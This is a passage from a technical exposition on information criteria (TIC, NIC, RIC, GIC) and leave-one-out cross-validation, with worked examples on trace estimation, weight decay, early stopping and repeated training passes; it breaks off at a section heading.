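D can be large even when the expected loss is low. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.01 and the model assigns it 0.0001, the error adds only 0.036 nats to the expected loss, but D is 0.98. For Laplace data and a normal model, D is infinite because the normal density falls much faster in the tails, but the trace term is only 3.5. The bound therefore implies that a nearly correct model has nearly equal matrices, but an analyst can't use it to work out how large the trace term is for a model that is clearly wrong.

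The trace term Tr(H⁻¹C) can also be far from d when C and H are nearly equal. It differs from d by Tr(H⁻¹(C − H)), and H⁻¹ magnifies any discrepancy between C and H in directions where the loss has little curvature.

### Estimating the trace from a sample

To compute TIC, an analyst evaluates the gradient of each example's loss at θ̂ and the Hessian Ĥ of the training loss there. The plug-in estimate of the trace term is then

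(1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(θ̂, xᵢ)ᵀ Ĥ⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, xᵢ)

This equals Tr(Ĥ⁻¹Ĉ), where Ĉ is the average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ over the training examples. For the normal model, it equals (κ̂ + 1)/2, where κ̂ is the sample kurtosis.

The estimate of the trace term can be very noisy. In the normal model it uses fourth powers of the data, so a single point can dominate it. Suppose 99 points have mean 0, variance 1, no skewness and a kurtosis of 3, and the hundredth lies at 5. That point raises the estimate from about 2 to about 3.4, nearly the value for Laplace data.

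The sampling error of a fourth moment depends on the eighth moment, which is very large for heavy-tailed data. For n = 100, the large-sample formula gives the estimated trace term a standard deviation of 0.24 if the data are normal and 1.7 if they are Laplace. The Laplace value is larger than the difference of 1.5 between the true trace term and AIC's count. With 1,000 Laplace examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.54 and the estimate becomes useful. When the kurtosis is infinite, every sample still gives a finite estimate, with no indication that the correction does not exist.

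Inverting Ĥ adds both noise and bias. Suppose a parameter's curvature and gradient variance are both 0.1, so it contributes 1 to the trace term. If the estimated curvature is 0.05 in half of all samples and 0.15 in the other half, it is right on average, but the estimated contribution is 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33.

A second bias acts in the opposite direction: the fit has reduced the gradients on the training examples, so Ĉ tends to be too small. Consider a correct regression model with 20 coefficients, a known noise variance of 1, and 100 examples that all influence the fit equally. The squared residuals average 0.8 instead of 1, and the plug-in estimate averages 16 instead of 20. The plug-in estimate would average 24 if it were computed with new outcomes at the same inputs and the same θ̂. If the model also estimates the noise variance, that estimate shrinks by the same factor as the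 squared residuals, and the coefficients' share of the trace returns to 20.

*Information-Corrected Estimation* notes that the plug-in trace differs from d in finite samples even for a correct model. When Thomas and colleagues tested TIC on neural networks, they computed H and C on test data. This avoids the shrinkage of the training gradients but requires held-out examples, which an information criterion is supposed to make unnecessary.

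### Stabilising the trace in mortgage models

With more parameters, the inversion itself can fail. Ward (2023), in *Improving the Performance and Stability of TIC and ICE*, studied this problem using mortgage records from Freddie Mac, a large American buyer of home loans. The task was to predict whether a borrower who is up to date will pay next month, miss the payment or pay off the loan. ITEM, an automated procedure that builds classifiers from simple curves, produced 2,123 models with 2 to 83 parameters.

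Ward compared AIC, direct TIC and a stabilised version of TIC with the loss on a test set. Direct TIC inverts the whole of Ĥ. The stabilised version keeps only the diagonal of Ĥ, so the trace becomes a sum of ratios, one for each parameter. Where a diagonal entry is negative or too small to compute reliably, the squared gradient replaces it and the ratio becomes 1.

| Parameters | Models | Ĥ numerically singular | Direct trace negative | Stabilised trace ÷ d | Error of AIC | Error of direct TIC | Error of stabilised TIC |
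|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 529 | 6% | 9% | 1.09 | 0.0026 | 0.0563 | 0.0026 |
| 10–19 | 356 | 71% | 25% | 0.97 | 0.0030 | 0.0112 | 0.0030 |
| 20–29 | 459 | 98% | 19% | 0.85 | 0.0030 | 0.0029 | 0.0030 |
| 30 or more | 779 | 100% | 21% | 0.79 | 0.0031 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |

The errors are average absolute differences from the test loss, in nats per example. "Numerically singular" means the ratio of the smallest to the largest scale in the matrix is below about 10⁻¹⁶, the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. A negative trace term is impossible at a true minimum with an invertible Ĥ, so the calculation failed wherever the term was negative. Stabilisation removed all the negative values, and the lowest stabilised value was 0.53 per parameter.

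Part of the instability may come from the inputs' units. Ward reports that the inputs span more than nine orders of magnitude, from loan balances to small differences in interest rates. Curvature changes with the square of the units, so this range alone could spread the entries of Ĥ over eighteen orders of magnitude. The exact trace term doesn't depend on units, and rescaling the inputs first might have prevented some of the failures.

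The table does not show that the stabilised trace predicts test loss better than the parameter count, since the two errors differ by at most 0.0001 nats. They are similar partly by construction, because the diagonal version of the trace gives exactly d when H = C and counts 1 for any parameter whose curvature is unreliable.

The errors of direct TIC are also less informative than they look. In the smallest group, one model with an error of 28.4 accounts for almost the whole average, which would be about 0.0025 without it. In the two largest groups, direct TIC does as well as AIC even though about a fifth of its trace terms are negative. The correction must be tiny there compared with the other sources of error, so these data are of little use for telling a good trace estimate from a bad one.

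The trace term can also serve for fitting. Information-corrected estimation (ICE), which Ward developed with Matthew Dixon, chooses the θ that minimises

training loss at θ + Tr(H⁻¹C)/n, with both matrices evaluated at θ

instead of adding the correction after the fit. *Information-Corrected Estimation* points out that Takeuchi's derivation covers only the maximum likelihood estimate, so the method needs a separate proof that the correction stays valid for nearby parameters.

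On the ITEM models, stabilised ICE lowered the average test loss by 0.00001 to 0.00003 nats, for example from 0.19725 to 0.19722 for models with 30 parameters or more. Without stabilisation, ICE made predictions worse, with a loss of 0.19806 in the same group. Ward reports high statistical significance for most groups, but the models are not independent trials because they all share one dataset.

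The gains were larger where ordinary fitting overfitted badly. Ward enlarged one ITEM model step by step, up to 764 parameters. ICE reduced the test loss from 0.2179 to 0.2142 with 300 to 399 parameters, but increased it in the two models with more than 700. In four small neural-network classifiers, with 36 to 291 parameters, ICE removed most of the overfitting on small training sets, while maximum likelihood did slightly better on very large ones. The software offered no standard regularisation, so Ward could not compare ICE with it there.

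### Whether TIC is worth its noise

Many statisticians keep using AIC for models they know to be wrong, and Burnham and Anderson defend the practice. They accept that TIC is more general but warn that it needs quite large samples to estimate the trace reliably. They add that the trace is close to d in many cases anyway, and they describe AIC as "a parsimonious approach to TIC". They recommend AIC or its small-sample version, AICc.

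AIC's count d can be biased, but it has no sampling error, so it can be closer to the true trace term than an unbiased estimate would be. With 100 examples from a Laplace distribution, the count is off by 1.5 and the plug-in estimate is typically off by 1.7. With 1,000 examples, the count is still off by 1.5, but the estimate is typically off by about 0.5.

Reschenhofer's argument is about choosing between models and would apply even if the trace were known. Reschenhofer (1999), in *Improved Estimation of the Expected Kullback–Leibler Discrepancy in Case of Misspecification*, derived expressions for AIC's bias under misspecification and used them to improve the estimate. In the examples he studied in detail, the improved criteria selected nearly the same models as severely biased ones. His 2026 paper attributes this to the penalties differing most where the misspecification is most evident,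 which is also where the likelihood term determines the choice regardless of the penalty.

For the Laplace data, the best normal model has an expected loss 0.072 nats higher than the best Laplace model. At n = 100, the normal model's correction is 0.020 with AIC and 0.035 with the trace. These corrections differ by 0.015, about a fifth of the gap in expected loss, so the Laplace model will usually score better with either correction. At about 20 examples, the difference between the corrections would be as large as the gap in expected loss.

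*Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* places AIC and TIC in the same family because, for losses summed over the whole sample, the expected penalty of each approaches a constant as n grows. The difference in total fit between a good and a bad model grows in proportion to n, so it eventually exceeds any fixed difference in penalties.

Mild misspecification is less of a problem for AIC than one might expect. Hjort (2026), in *Estimation in moderately misspecified models*, asks how wrong a narrow model can be before adding one more parameter improves its estimates. He finds a "tolerance radius" within which the narrow model, though wrong, is more precise. The same trade-off appears in the test loss. Suppose the extra parameter has true value γ and curvature H, and is unrelated to the others. Leaving it out raises the test loss by about ½Hγ², while estimating it raises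 the loss by 1/(2n). The two increases are equal when γ is one standard error from zero, a distance that shrinks like 1/√n. At that distance from the narrow model, H and C also differ by an amount of order 1/√n, so d is nearly the right correction when the two models have similar test losses.

Both arguments require a candidate that corrects the misspecification, and often there is none. Suppose an analyst uses Poisson regression to decide which of several predictors matter, and the counts have three times the variance that the model implies. Every candidate has this fault, so comparing their likelihoods doesn't reveal it. Adding a useless predictor lowers the total training loss by 1.5 nats on average, but AIC's penalty for it is only 1 nat. AIC therefore includes a useless predictor in 41 per cent of samples, compared with 16 per cent when the model is correct. With 20 independent useless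 predictors, it would select about eight instead of three. A larger sample doesn't help, because neither the reduction in loss nor the penalty depends on n. With the correct trace, the penalty is 3 nats and the rate returns to 16 per cent.

*Model Selection Principles in Misspecified Models* (2010) derives a generalised AIC that uses the trace as its penalty and reports that the trace can improve selection in small samples even when the model is correct. This goes against the usual advice to reserve TIC for large samples, though the benefit presumably depends on how noisy the trace is in a given model.

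Burnham and Anderson do not recommend plain AIC for overdispersed counts either. In their book they estimate a single inflation factor ĉ from the largest model, as its chi-square goodness-of-fit statistic divided by the degrees of freedom. The resulting criterion, QAIC, divides the log-likelihood by ĉ and keeps the penalty of 2d. Multiplied by ĉ/(2n), it becomes

training loss + ĉd/n

which is TIC's form for the case where C is ĉ times H. They would expect ĉ to lie between 1 and about 4. Values of 6 to 10 usually mean that the model also has the wrong structure, which no adjustment of the penalty can repair.

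QAIC requires estimating one number instead of TIC's two d × d matrices, so it avoids most of the estimation noise. It works when the extra variation affects all parameters alike. In the regression with noisy ends, the slope needs a larger factor than the intercept, and a single ĉ can't provide both.

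## NIC: other losses, penalties and stochastic gradient training

AIC, TIC and QAIC all correct the log loss of a maximum likelihood fit. People who train neural networks often minimise some other loss and add a penalty to it. Their training algorithm also only comes close to the minimum. Murata and colleagues designed NIC for this case.

### The theorem

They replace the loss on each example by a penalised loss,

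penalised loss = ℓ(θ, x) + r(θ)

Here ℓ can be any smooth loss, and the penalty r depends only on the parameters. A common choice is weight decay, r(θ) = ½λ‖θ‖², which favours small weights. In this section θ̂ minimises the average penalised loss on the training examples, and θ* minimises its expectation. The two matrices of the theory become

- Q, the second derivatives of the expected penalised loss at θ*, which equal H plus the curvature of the penalty;
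- G, the covariance across examples of the gradient of the penalised loss at θ*.

The penalty is the same for every example, so it adds curvature to Q but does not add to the gradient spread measured by G. With the penalty, the average gradient of ℓ at θ* is −∇r(θ*) instead of zero. Averaging ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ without including the penalty's gradient therefore overestimates G.

Three lemmas lead to the main theorem. The first two concern stochastic gradient descent on a fixed training set: after long training with a small fixed step, the parameters are scattered around θ̂ with a covariance proportional to the step size, and their distribution approaches a normal one as the step shrinks. The third is the sandwich formula, with Q and G in place of H and C. Theorem 1 then states that, on average,

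penalised test loss = penalised training loss + Tr(GQ⁻¹)/n + (terms of order n^(−3/2))

NIC is the right-hand side without its last terms, with G and Q estimated from the training examples. With log loss and no penalty, Q = H and G = C, so NIC becomes TIC. If the model is also correct, the trace is d and NIC becomes AIC. Murata and colleagues recommend NIC only for nested models, and they expect the trace to still have a limiting value where Q becomes singular.

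For other losses, the trace has the units of the loss, so it is no longer a number of parameters. One example is the loss ½(y − f(x))² without a penalty, where f(x) is the network's output. If the network can represent the true function and the noise has variance σ², then G = σ²Q and the trace is σ²d, where d is the number of weights. With ten weights and a noise variance of 4, the trace is 40, and dividing it by the variance gives the number of weights.

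The penalty r(θ) appears in both the penalised training loss and the penalised test loss, so it cancels from their difference. The same correction, Tr(GQ⁻¹)/n, therefore applies to the plain training loss. Comparisons between penalties of different strengths should use this corrected plain loss, because a stronger penalty raises the penalised loss even where it improves the predictions.

### Scatter from a fixed step size

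Each step of stochastic gradient descent picks one training example at random and subtracts ε times the gradient of that example's loss from θ. At θ̂ the average gradient is zero but the individual gradients are not, so with a fixed ε the parameters keep moving.

With one parameter, let u be the current distance from θ̂. A step changes it to

u − ε(Qu + ξ)

where ξ is the random part of the gradient and has variance G. Once the scatter is stable, its variance v must be the same before and after a step, so v = (1 − εQ)²v + ε²G. For small ε this gives v ≈ εG/(2Q). With several parameters, the covariance is εV, where V solves QV + VQ = G.

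The scatter raises the loss by ½Qv = εG/4. For several parameters the rise is ½ε Tr(QV), and taking the trace of both sides of QV + VQ = G shows that this equals (ε/4)Tr(G). The curvature Q cancels because a sharper minimum keeps the parameters closer to it but also raises the loss more for a given deviation.

In their 1992 paper, Murata and colleagues give the two expected losses separately. In the present notation, with L(θ*) now the expected penalised loss at θ*, they are

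training loss ≈ L(θ*) − Tr(GQ⁻¹)/(2n) + (ε/4)Tr(G)

test loss ≈ L(θ*) + Tr(GQ⁻¹)/(2n) + (ε/4)Tr(G)

The scatter from stochastic gradient steps raises the training and test losses by the same amount, so the gap between them does not change. The scatter is centred on θ̂ for every training set, so on average it neither adds to nor offsets the error in θ̂. For the mean of 100 values with variance 1, exact minimisation gives an average training loss of 0.495 and an average test loss of 0.505. A step size of 0.1 raises them to about 0.521 and 0.531, leaving the gap at 0.01.

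The training loss in NIC should therefore be the loss at the parameters that training produced. Using the lower loss at θ̂ instead would underestimate the test loss by (ε/4)Tr(G). More data do not remove this term, but a smaller step reduces it, and averaging the gradients of B randomly chosen examples at each step divides it by B.

The result is local. Murata and colleagues assume that training starts near the best parameter and runs long enough that the starting point no longer matters.

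### Moody's effective number of parameters

Moody (1991), in *The Effective Number of Parameters*, had already asked how weight decay changes the correction for squared error. The simplest case is ridge regression, which fits a linear function θᵀx by minimising the average of

½(y − θᵀx)² + ½λ‖θ‖²

Let S be the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs, which is their covariance matrix if they have mean zero. The eigenvalues sᵢ of S measure how widely the inputs spread in each of d perpendicular directions. Differentiating the penalised loss twice gives Q = S + λI, where I is the identity matrix.

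For G, Moody holds the inputs fixed and lets only the noise in the outcomes vary. The random part of an example's gradient is then the noise times x, so G = σ²S. Both matrices are diagonal in the directions of the eigenvectors, so the trace is a sum of ratios:

Tr(GQ⁻¹) = σ² Σ sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ)

Dividing by σ² gives the effective number of parameters, Σ sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ). In each direction the data supply curvature sᵢ and the penalty supplies λ, so the ratio is the data's share of the total. With eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.1 and λ = 1, the shares are 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09. Three parameters count as 1.5. Raising λ to 10 lowers the count to 0.6, and λ = 0 restores it to 3. (Moody adds the penalty to the total squared error, so his λ is n times as large.)

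With the penalty, noise no longer changes training and test loss by equal amounts. Without it, noise would lower the training loss and raise the test loss by 3/(2n) each. In the example with λ = 1 and σ² = 1, noise lowers the plain training loss by 1.92/(2n) and raises the plain test loss by 1.08/(2n). The correction is still the sum of the two changes, which is 1.5/n in this example.

For linear regression the formula is exact at any n if the inputs are fixed, the noise is independent with equal variance, and the analyst chose λ without looking at the outcomes. It can be wrong for new inputs because ridge regression shrinks the coefficients, which causes a systematic error that varies with x and adds to G. Suppose a single normal input has variance 1, the true coefficient is 2, and σ² and λ are both 1. The best penalised coefficient is 1, which leaves a residual of x plus noise. Then G =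 3 and Q = 2, so the trace is 1.5, while Moody's formula gives 0.5. Murata and colleagues say that NIC reduces to Moody's number when the noise is additive, but with a penalty the shrinkage error must also be small.

For a neural network, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights can approximately replace x if the output is nearly linear in the weights close to the fit. Moody also derived a fuller formula that keeps the curvature of the network's output. He tested both formulas on a sum of three sigmoids (S-shaped curves), fitted with weight decay to ten training sets of 50 noisy points each. The fuller formula agreed, within experimental error, with the effective number of parameters implied by the measured training and test errors. The linearised formula disagreed except when λ was very large.

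### Penalised likelihood and robust estimates

NIC uses one loss for both fitting and evaluation. Shibata treats the case in which an analyst fits by penalised likelihood but judges the result by its plain log loss. His regularisation information criterion (RIC), converted to the scale used here, is

training loss without the penalty + Tr(GQ⁻¹)/n

and it becomes TIC when the penalty is zero. Because every penalty strength is judged by the same loss, the criterion can choose λ as well as the model. Shibata fitted polynomials to a hundred noisy points from a known curve. AIC and TIC both selected order 5. RIC selected order 4 with a small penalty, which he describes as still overfitting, though the shrinkage compensated for it.

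Choosing λ this way adds optimism that the trace omits, because the trace is calculated as if λ were fixed in advance. When the model is a single mean with known variance 1, minimising RIC over λ multiplies the sample mean x̄ by 1 − 1/(nx̄²), or by zero if that is negative. The trace equals this factor. If the true mean is 0, the trace averages 0.15 over normal samples, while n times the actual optimism is 0.48.

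The generalised information criterion (GIC), which Konishi and Kitagawa introduced in 1996, drops the requirement that θ̂ minimise anything. Kitagawa and Konishi (2009), in *Bias and variance reduction techniques for bootstrap information criteria*, describe it for any estimate that depends smoothly on the distribution of the data. The ingredient it needs is the influence function, the rate at which the estimate moves when a little extra weight goes to an example at x. The correction is

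−(1/n) E[∇ℓ(θ*, x)ᵀ · influence of x]

where θ* is now the value to which the estimate converges. For maximum likelihood the influence is −H⁻¹∇ℓ, and the expression becomes Tr(H⁻¹C)/n.

For example, an analyst might estimate the centre of a unit-variance normal model by the sample median, to limit the effect of outliers. The correction then depends on how much the median moves with the sample mean, which minimises the training loss. The influence of x on the median is ±1/(2g), where g is the density of the data at the median and the sign depends on which side of the median x lies. For Laplace data with variance 2, g is ½ and the average distance from the centre is 1, so the correction is 1/n, compared with 2/n for the sample mean. For normal data with variance 1, both corrections are 1/n, even though the median is less precise and so has the higher test loss.

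| Criterion | How the analyst fits θ | Loss that the criterion estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | maximum likelihood, correct model | log loss |
| TIC | maximum likelihood | log loss |
| NIC | minimum of any smooth loss plus a fixed penalty | the same penalised loss |
| RIC | maximum penalised likelihood | log loss without the penalty |
| GIC | any estimate with an influence function | log loss |

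GIC applies to many estimators, but someone must derive the influence function for each one. Kitagawa and Konishi study an alternative that replaces this algebra with computation. It draws new samples with replacement from the data, refits the model to each, and averages the difference between the refitted model's loss on the original data and its loss on the new sample. They reduce the simulation noise by leaving out a part of this difference that has zero mean and large variance, which corresponds to the chance difference in the derivation above.

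Regularisation can also change the loss itself. Lattice physicists can stabilise a fit by raising the smallest eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix instead of ignoring correlations altogether. This alters the likelihood, so corrected losses from differently regularised fits estimate different quantities. *A regularization-independent Information Criterion for correlated data* changes the correction so that the corrected loss always estimates the loss under the original covariance matrix. In a test with one dataset and one model, the usual extension of AIC drifted by up to about 42 units on the −2 log-likelihood scale as the regularisation grew stronger, while the new criterion stayed within one unit of the ordinary AIC.

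### Stopping early

Stopping training before it reaches the minimum acts much like a penalty. Suppose full-batch gradient descent starts at θ = 0 in the regression above, with λ = 0. After k steps of size ε, it has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − εsᵢ)ᵏ of the distance to the minimum in direction i. For fixed inputs, the sum of these fractions is exactly the effective number of parameters. The table uses ε = 0.05.

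| Eigenvalue | Ridge, λ = 1 | 12 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Sum | 1.50 | 1.52 | 2.39 | 2.99 |

After 12 steps the count is close to that of ridge regression. TIC or unpenalised NIC would still give a count of three, so both overcorrect here, as in the earlier example of a search that stopped halfway to the sample mean.

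*Statistical Theory of Overtraining* (Amari, Murata and colleagues, 1995) analysed whether stopping training early lowers the test loss, assuming log loss, a correct model and many examples. In coordinates where the Fisher matrix is the identity, the excess test loss is half the squared distance from θ*. Close to θ̂ the training path is nearly a straight line. In half of all cases it approaches θ̂ from the side away from θ*, and stopping early never helps. In the other half it passes somewhat closer to θ* before it reaches θ̂, but with many parameters the path is almost perpendicular to the line between θ̂ and θ*, so stopping early gains little. Even with perfect knowledge of when to stop, the average reduction in test loss is equivalent to removing half a parameter, or 1/(4n) nats by the paper's geometry.

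In practice, an analyst uses a validation set to decide when to stop, which leaves fewer examples for training. When the number of parameters d is large, the best share to hold out is 1/√(2d), or about 7 per cent for 100 parameters. Even with that split, the excess test loss is about 14 per cent higher than it would be after minimising the training loss on all the examples.

Simulations with a network of 108 parameters agreed with this when there were more than about 30 examples per parameter. With fewer examples, where the second-order theory is least reliable, early stopping improved the test loss considerably. *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation* (Amari, Murata and colleagues, 1997), a longer account, explains this informally. When data are scarce, θ̂ is typically so far from θ* that the starting point is no longer distant by comparison. Most training paths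 then pass θ* on their way to θ̂, so stopping early helps in nearly every sample.

### One pass and repeated passes

If training uses every example only once, there is a simpler way to avoid optimism. Let θₖ₋₁ be the parameters just before the update on example k. They depend only on earlier examples, so for independent draws

E[ℓ(θₖ₋₁, xₖ)] = E[L(θₖ₋₁)]

A loss recorded before each update is therefore an unbiased estimate of the test loss at that moment. This holds for any loss and any model, including singular models, and requires no Hessian.

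However, the parameters change during training, so the recorded losses come from different parameter values. Suppose a program estimates the mean of data with variance 1 by updating a running average. The expected loss recorded on the hundredth example is 0.505, about the same as the final test loss. The expected average over the second to the hundredth example is 0.526, because it includes the poor early estimates. An analyst who wants the final test loss should average only the losses from the end of the run.

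The finished model depends on the examples it was trained on, so its loss is biased when it is scored on them again. The running average ends at the ordinary sample mean, so its training loss averages 0.495 and the full correction of 1/n applies. In other problems the bias can have the opposite sign. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) analyses a stylised one-pass model with a well-tuned, large step size. Each update overshoots its own training point in directions that matter only for that point, but improves a direction that all examples share, so at every step the error on the whole training set rises while the error on new data falls.

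The identity no longer holds once a second pass begins, because the parameters now depend on every example. In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) construct convex problems in which the standard step size gives an excess test loss of order 1/√n after one pass. After a second pass, the excess no longer shrinks as n grows. These are worst-case problems, in which the losses have kinks and the parameters outnumber the examples.

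Repeated passes over the data help in ordinary linear regression. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that, for large n, the excess test loss after one pass is at least a constant times κσ²d/n, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of H. With many passes and a suitable step size, it falls to σ²d/(2n), the excess loss of the exact minimiser. Training for a single pass therefore avoids optimism in the loss curve but may produce a worse model.

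Language models make this a practical choice, because their training runs increasingly repeat text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and measured their loss on held-out text. A token (a word or piece of a word) in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after four to five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300. The recorded loss is therefore already biased in the second pass, while repetition is still improving the model. Later passes can make the model worse. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same amount of unique text ended with a higher held-out loss.

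Repeated training does much more damage when text is scarce. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), a model with 336 million parameters trained repeatedly on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its validation loss reached a minimum of 4.89 nats after about five passes and had risen to 7.61 by pass 32. With 45 parameters per token, the fixed-d expansion behind NIC gives no reliable correction for this run, so measuring the gap between training and held-out loss requires held-out text.

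## The same correction from leaving out one example at a time

An analyst can hold out data without giving up much of the training set. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model to n − 1 examples, records the loss on the remaining one, and repeats this until every example has had its turn. With θ̂₋ᵢ for the parameter fitted without example i,

leave-one-out loss = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ̂₋ᵢ, xᵢ)

Since θ̂₋ᵢ doesn't depend on xᵢ, each term's expectation is the expected test loss of a model fitted to n − 1 examples. Plutowski, Sakata and White, in *Cross-Validation Estimates IMSE*, show that for squared error, two common forms of cross-validation give unbiased estimates of the error averaged over training sets of a given size.

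When the model is a single mean, leaving out a point multiplies its distance from the fitted mean by n/(n − 1). For ten points with variance 1, the leave-one-out loss averages 0.556, slightly above the test loss of 0.55 because each fit uses only nine points.

### How far one example moves the fit

Exact leave-one-out cross-validation requires fitting the model n times, but for large n a formula can replace those fits. Stone (1977) derived the formula for log loss in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*.

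Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i's loss at θ̂. All n gradients add up to zero there, so without example i the others add up to −gᵢ. The total curvature of the remaining losses is about nĤ, and their minimum therefore lies at

θ̂₋ᵢ ≈ θ̂ + Ĥ⁻¹gᵢ/n

This is the influence function of the previous section with its sign reversed, because the example loses its weight of 1/n instead of gaining more. The move raises the loss on example i by about gᵢᵀĤ⁻¹gᵢ/n. Averaging over the examples gives

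leave-one-out loss ≈ training loss + Tr(Ĥ⁻¹Ĉ)/n

The correction is the plug-in estimate used in TIC. Stone calls his argument heuristic and notes that little more can be said about the trace without further assumptions. The trace becomes the parameter count only under his "key assumption" that the model is true. His title names Akaike's criterion, but his general result matches Takeuchi's, which he does not cite.

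In the earlier example of overdispersed counts, leave-one-out therefore penalizes a useless predictor by about the correct 3 nats in large samples, even if the analyst has not noticed the overdispersion. But it still sometimes keeps useless parameters. Stone shows that when two nested models are both true, k extra parameters change the total score by ½χ² − k, where χ² has k degrees of freedom. For one extra parameter, this change is positive, and so favours the larger model, in 16 per cent of samples, as with AIC.

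The equivalence extends to penalised fits. Liu proved that Moody's criterion and cross-validation agree asymptotically for squared error. WAIC, a criterion for Bayesian models, similarly agrees asymptotically with Bayesian cross-validation.

### Leverage

In linear regression, the leave-one-out error has an exact formula, so we can see when the approximation becomes inaccurate. The leverage hᵢ of an example is how much its fitted value rises when its outcome yᵢ rises by 1. If X is the matrix of inputs, with one row per example, then hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to d, so their average is d/n.

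Let ŷ₋ᵢ be the prediction for example i from the fit without it. If yᵢ happened to equal ŷ₋ᵢ, adding the example would not change the fit, since the fit would already pass through it. Moving the outcome from ŷ₋ᵢ to its actual value yᵢ raises the fitted value by hᵢ(yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ). The ordinary residual rᵢ is therefore (1 − hᵢ)(yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ), which gives

leave-one-out squared error = rᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ)²

The trace correction uses the loss ½rᵢ², whose gradient is −rᵢxᵢ, so gᵢᵀĤ⁻¹gᵢ/n = rᵢ²hᵢ. On the scale of squared error, the corrected value is rᵢ²(1 + 2hᵢ). The factor 1 + 2hᵢ contains the first two terms in the expansion of the exact formula, which continues with 3hᵢ² and 4hᵢ³.

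The trace correction makes two approximations. It computes how θ̂ moves when one example is left out using the curvature of all n examples, including that one, and it treats the loss on the left-out example as linear over that move. The third column below uses only the first approximation.

| Leverage h | Exact multiplier of r² | Approximate move, exact loss: (1 + h)² | Trace correction: 1 + 2h |
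|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.108 | 1.103 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.563 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 3.61 | 2.8 |

Most of the error at high leverage comes from the first shortcut. An example with h = 0.9 supplies most of the curvature that constrains its own fitted value, and leaving the example out also removes that curvature.

A single unusual input can produce such a case. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to ten points with inputs 1 to 9 and 30. The last point has a leverage of 0.91, so the line passes close to it whatever its outcome. Fitting the line to the other nine points multiplies the last point's squared error by 133, while the trace correction multiplies it by 2.8.

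### Keeping the leverage factor

Approximate leave-one-out methods avoid the first shortcut without refitting. *On Optimal Generalizability in Parametric Learning* (Beirami, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2017) takes one Newton step from θ̂ towards θ̂₋ᵢ, using the Hessian of the other n − 1 examples, and then computes the actual loss on example i at the new parameter. A Newton step jumps to the minimum of the quadratic that matches the current gradient and curvature. With d fixed, the error in the parameter is of order 1/n², while the move is of order 1/n. The step is exact for a quadratic loss with a quadratic penalty. In linear regression it reproduces the formula above, known from Allen's PRESS statistic of 1974.

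Many models, including logistic and Poisson regression, use the parameters only through a linear prediction tᵢ = xᵢᵀθ̂. Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to that prediction, and let aᵢ = xᵢᵀ(nĤ)⁻¹xᵢ, where Ĥ includes the curvature of any penalty. The prediction without example i is then approximately

tᵢ + uᵢaᵢ/(1 − vᵢaᵢ)

and vᵢaᵢ plays the part of the leverage. Suppose a logistic model gives probability 0.9 to an outcome that occurred, and aᵢ is 5. Then uᵢ = −0.1, vᵢ = 0.09 and the leverage is 0.45. The step lowers the probability to 0.78 and raises the loss from 0.105 to 0.244 nats, while the trace correction, which adds uᵢ²aᵢ, raises it only to 0.155.

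Beirami and colleagues tested their method on logistic regression with 400 parameters, fitted to 200 images of the handwritten digits 2 and 3. They compared it with an influence-function estimate, which approximates leave-one-out but omits the leverage factor. The table shows average losses in nats for some of the penalty strengths they tried.

| Penalty strength | Training loss | Test loss | Exact leave-one-out | Newton step | Influence function |
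|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 | 0.064 | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.091 |
| 1.67 | 0.047 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.073 |
| 0.83 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.056 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.122 | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.011 |

The exact and Newton estimates both select a penalty of 1.67, which is close to the best one. The influence-function estimate keeps falling as the penalty weakens, so, like the training loss, it selects the most overfitted model. The images the model fitted worst show why. One had a training loss of 0.15 nats and an exact leave-one-out loss of 12.0. The Newton estimate for that image was 11.5, but the influence-function estimate was 0.39.

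Thomas and colleagues describe this method as similar to TIC, and they are right when the leverages are small. Beirami and colleagues prove that expanding the loss as well gives a trace-type correction, which differs by order 1/n² for fixed d, but they warn that this correction underestimates overfitting.

For models with a linear prediction, the leverage factor needs almost no extra computation. Leaving out one example changes the Hessian by a multiple of xᵢxᵢᵀ, so a standard matrix identity gives all n inverses from a single one. The plug-in trace already requires that inverse and every aᵢ. According to *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error* (Rahnama Rad and Maleki, 2018), the computation after the fit grows like d³ + nd², or like n³ + n²d if there are fewer examples than parameters. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) timed a regression with 800 examples and 800 coefficients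 in *Approximate Leave-One-Out for Fast Parameter Tuning in High Dimensions*. One fit took 0.56 seconds, the fit plus approximate leave-one-out took 0.77 seconds, and exact leave-one-out took 438 seconds.

This saves less computation in a general neural network, because the simple identity no longer applies when one example can change the Hessian in many directions at once.

### Penalties with kinks

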